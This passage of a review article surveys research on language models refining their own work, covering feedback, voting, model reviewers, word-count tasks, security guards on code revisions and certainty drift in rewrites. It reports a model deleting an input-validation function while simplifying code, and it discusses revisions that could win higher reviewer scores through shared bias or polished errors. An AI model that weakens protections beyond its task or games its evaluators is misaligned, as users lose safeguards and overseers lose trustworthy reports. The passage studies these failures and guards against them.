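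The largest gain was on the MATH500 set, where the smallest model's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%. Criticism explains little of this gain, because the same model reached 55.6% when the researchers asked for a correction without a critique. Some of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, since a program has to extract each final answer and a rewrite may only present that answer more clearly. Chen and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that separates the effect of feedback from the effects of resampling, corrected formatting and extra computation, all of which can inflate a simple before-and-after comparison.

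More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy. On one set of competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so some of the variation is probably chance.

For some models and rounds, corrections to individual solutions spoiled more answers than they fixed. Much of this damage didn't show in the final answers because they were chosen by vote. In a geometry problem with the answer 28°, one solution was right after two and three rounds but ended at 112°. Two others ended at 62° and 152°, and the remaining five outvoted all three. In the paper's example of a successful critique, the model criticised a solution whose answer was already 28° and proposed an equation that would make the angle −34°, though its rewrite still arrived at 28°.

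Voting therefore protects against random errors, which differ from one attempt to the next, but not against a bias that all eight attempts share. It also needs answers that a program can count, which rules out essays and reports.

### What outside information adds

A simple model shows why the evaluator's information matters. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right. Suppose the evaluator sends back a share *t* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, and each rewrite has a chance *g* of being right. Then

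change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *t* · *g* − *a* · *f* · (1 − *g*)

The table assumes that 80% of the answers start out right and that 60% of the rewrites are right.

| Evaluator | Wrong answers sent back | Right answers sent back | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell right from wrong | 50% | 50% | 6.0% | 16.0% | −10.0 |
| Somewhat informed | 90% | 30% | 10.8% | 9.6% | +1.2 |
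| Well informed | 90% | 5% | 10.8% | 1.6% | +9.2 |

An evaluator that can't tell right from wrong helps only if *g* is greater than *a*, so the rewrites have to be more accurate than the answers they replace. Outside information can improve the evaluator's choice of what to send back, and it can also raise *g* by telling the reviser what to fix. (In practice *g* is probably lower for answers that start out wrong, because those questions tend to be harder.)

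In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside information, and that trying could make their answers worse. By 2026, almost every new system in Chen and colleagues' survey based its criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running a program or a retrieved document. However, the models of 2023 are now far out of date, and Bilal and colleagues showed that refinement without outside information can help when a vote follows it.

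Xu and colleagues tested outside feedback on GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini, the same models that had overrated their own Yoruba translations. The feedback came from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with a reference. It included the location, type and severity of each error, but not the reference or a suggested correction. Over five rounds, all three models' translations improved consistently on the automatic metric BLEURT.

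GPT-4 had not repaired the mistranslated sentence about the formerly diabetic mice using its own feedback, but with the reference-based feedback the human rater's score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1, for "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic". GPT-4's Yoruba was evidently good enough to repair the sentence once the feedback identified the errors, so for this sentence at least, the obstacle was evaluation rather than revision.

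BLEURT probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Both BLEURT and InstructScore compare the translation with the same reference, so the feedback may also have moved the wording closer to the reference without making the translation more accurate. The human scores suggest a real gain, but they cover only the mice sentence.

This kind of feedback is also unavailable in ordinary use, because someone who already has a good translation doesn't need to refine another. The experiment is more useful as an estimate of what a better evaluator could achieve. Other tasks have practical substitutes for a reference, such as tests for a program or source notes for a summary. For questions with a single answer, an evaluator can also commit to its own answer before judging the one it is given.

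### New experiments and a second reviewer

A rejected scientific paper has no reference version, but a system can gather new evidence about its claims. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that edits a paper's code, runs further experiments and rewrites the manuscript. A model reviewer then reads the new manuscript, searches the literature and writes a review. The agent keeps all earlier drafts, reviews and scores, but the reviewer never sees them. The researchers ran this loop for five rounds on 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances.

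The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. Because this reviewer had also guided the revisions, the researchers used a second one, Stanford Reviewer, whose reviews the agent never saw. Its average score, again taking the best version of each paper, rose from 5.50 to 6.15.

Choosing the best version inflates both gains, because it favours lucky scores. If scores had a typical random error of 1 point and five revisions were no better than the original, the highest-scoring revision would still beat the original by about 1.16 points on average, which happens to be the gain that the first reviewer reported. Vats and colleagues list every score from that reviewer for ten randomly chosen papers. The average was 5.3 for the originals, 5.0 after the first revision and 5.8 after the last, compared with 6.6 for the best versions. Average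 scores across all 30 papers also rose over the rounds, so the papers did improve, but probably by much less than the gains for the best versions.

The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, thin evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. This was partly because the researchers told the agent to keep the central contribution and to record any objection that would require replacing it. The novelty objections seem to have been sound. When the researchers checked the 14 remaining objections that cited specific earlier work, all 23 cited papers existed and supported the reviewer's point.

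Vats and colleagues also compared the loop with a version that gave the agent the same general self-review prompt in every round. Scores rose much less with the general prompt, which suggests that specific criticism helps. But only the first reviewer scored this comparison, and revisions that follow its advice naturally address its criteria.

### Does agreement between two reviewers establish accuracy?

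Vats and colleagues take the second reviewer's higher scores as evidence that the papers really improved. The scores do make it less likely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of the first reviewer. To see what they leave open, write the two scores for a paper as

*s*₁ = *q* + *b* + *e*₁ and *s*₂ = *q* + *b* + *e*₂

where *q* is the paper's quality, *b* is a bias that both reviewers share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their separate errors. A second reviewer helps to expose the separate errors, but if revision raises *b*, both scores rise together. A shared bias is plausible, since six model reviewers all preferred confidently worded papers to cautious versions of the same papers.

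The reviewers also have limited access to the evidence. Under its prompt, the first reviewer does not audit code, so if the agent's program contained a mistake, a clear account of the wrong result could earn a higher score. The scores can't rule this out, even though running new experiments gives the agent a better chance of being right than rewording alone. Rerunning the final code and comparing its output with every number in the manuscript would test accuracy more directly.

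For each paper, the full five rounds cost about $65 and took about nine hours on one graphics processor. That may be cheap for a research project, but another round of rewording costs far less.

### When the feedback is complete

Even a perfect evaluator is not enough if the model can't use the feedback to fix its draft. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tests 19 models on writing tasks whose requirements a program can check. Some tasks require an exact word count and certain terms, others specify where particular words must appear, and others set the number of sentences while forbidding words or limiting sentence length. After each draft, the program reports every violation. The model revises until a draft meets all the requirements or it has made eight revisions.

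This design removes spoilage because the loop never revises a correct text, so every remaining failure is an incorrect text that the loop did not fix. Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table shows how many texts had met the exact word count and included the required terms.

| Model | First draft | After 2 revisions | After 4 | After 8 |
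|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revised the same drafts, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others, so better first drafts don't explain these differences. Some models barely responded to the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the program's feedback called for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more.

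In 85% of the failed word-count runs, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft at least once. Deleting the earlier dialogue but keeping the current draft and feedback made two small models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new in the next round. However, it raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 percentage points, so getting a model to stop repeating itself is much easier than getting it to fix the text.

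The strongest models now have little trouble acting on complete feedback, at least on tasks like these. But counting words is much simpler than correcting a false claim, and few reports come with a program that can list every error.

### Enforcing what must not change

Other remedies try to prevent spoilage. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* tests this approach on programs that start with working security measures. The framework first identifies code that protects the program, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. It then accepts a revision only if it passes four checks:

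1. The program still passes its tests.
2. A security scanner finds no new vulnerabilities.
3. The change stays within a size limit.
4. The protected code, or an approved equivalent, is still there.

If a revision fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it keeps failing, the framework restores the previous version. The researchers compared this with weaker protections on 96 chains of ten revisions each by GPT-5 Nano. In addition to running the scanner, they had Claude Opus 4.5 look for hidden flaws, such as a missing defence that the scanner has no rule for.

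| Protection | Chains with more serious flaws found by the scanner | Chains with more hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Reject revisions that fail the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject revisions that fail the scan | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject revisions that fail either | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full framework | 0% | 2.1% |

Instructions alone made almost no difference, reducing the number of chains in which hidden flaws increased from 12 to 10. The full framework reduced it to 2. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and it deleted the function that validated users' input. The scanner did not flag the change because the remaining code matched none of its rules, but the framework rejected it because the function was on its protected list.

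The scanner gate ended with a perfect score on its own measure but more hidden flaws than no protection. The researchers suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to make larger changes. However, the difference is only 20 chains against 12, which could be chance, and a model counted the hidden flaws. The full framework's advantage over no protection is harder to attribute to chance.

This protection also blocks some requested changes. With the full framework, the model completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 100% when nothing could reject its work. Total code changes fell by about a fifth. Without the feature that collects lessons from rejected attempts, the model completed only 66% of its tasks.

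The same principle could protect the facts in a report. A program could require each revision to keep every date, quotation and figure from the draft, which would counteract the reviser's tendency to remove them. But the rule would protect only what its designers thought to list. In the Tarrow Mill bridge example, a rule protecting the number 400 would still have allowed "400 carts in a week" to become "more than 400 carts every week".

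### Instructions, source checks and early stopping

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their rewriting prompts, first to preserve the meaning, then not to add unsupported content, and finally not to change how certain the text sounded. They averaged the results over five models and the sentences about scientific findings.

| Task | Certainty changed, original prompt | Certainty changed, all three instructions |
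|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Rewrite as news | 64.3% | 41.9% |

The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty by similar proportions, and only the third changed the balance between them. With all three instructions, 19.4% of the paraphrases sounded more certain than the original and about 21% sounded less certain.

The prompts therefore addressed revision bias but left most individual errors in place. This helps a publisher who doesn't want thousands of summaries to exaggerate on average, but is less help to a patient whose report is one of the 40%. Belem and colleagues tested the instructions only on single rewrites, so it isn't clear whether the balance would last over several rounds. Even if it did, the remaining errors could accumulate as random drift.

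Belem and colleagues propose catching errors in individual texts by comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change its certainty, but they did not measure how well this works. The result depends on which version is used as the source. Suppose a checker detects only changes of at least 0.1 on a certainty scale from 0 to 1, and each round adds 0.08. If the checker compares each revision with the previous draft, all of them pass and the text moves by 0.4 in five rounds, whereas a comparison with the original would reject the second revision, which has moved by 0.16.

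A source check addresses both revision bias and random drift, because it rejects unfaithful changes regardless of their cause. It requires at least one more model call per round, or two if the checker reads the texts in both orders, as Belem and colleagues' judge does. That judge's decisions match people's only moderately, so it would also reject some faithful rewrites. A source check also can't correct mistakes in the source. If it compares revisions with the model's first draft instead of the notes behind it, it will preserve the draft's errors too.

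Early stopping saves computation and has no drawback, but the right number of rounds depends on the task. In the experiments with exact feedback, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained another 29 percentage points on the word-count tasks between the fourth and eighth revisions. On the tasks that combined a required number of sentences with other limits, no model gained more than four points after the fourth revision. Continuing beyond eight rounds rarely helped. When the researchers continued 144 selected failures for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

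Stopping early limits the drift that accumulates over rounds, whether it comes from the reviser or from selection. In the chains of medical paraphrases, stopping after the first round would have avoided half of the rises in certainty that Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced by the fifth. It would have helped little with the scientific sentences, because most of their distortion came in the first rewrite.

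Stopping only when the evaluator accepts an answer is risky, because it may accept a polished error. It is better to choose the number of rounds by running the loop on sample tasks with known answers and counting how many answers each round corrects and how many it spoils. This resembles the occasional checks of true fitness in evolutionary algorithms. If the third round spoils more answers than it corrects, refinement on similar tasks should normally stop after the second, unless later rounds more than make up the loss.

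Even when accuracy is still rising, another round may not be worth the extra computation. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computation, including self-refinement, debate and voting. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took roughly 20 times as much computation.
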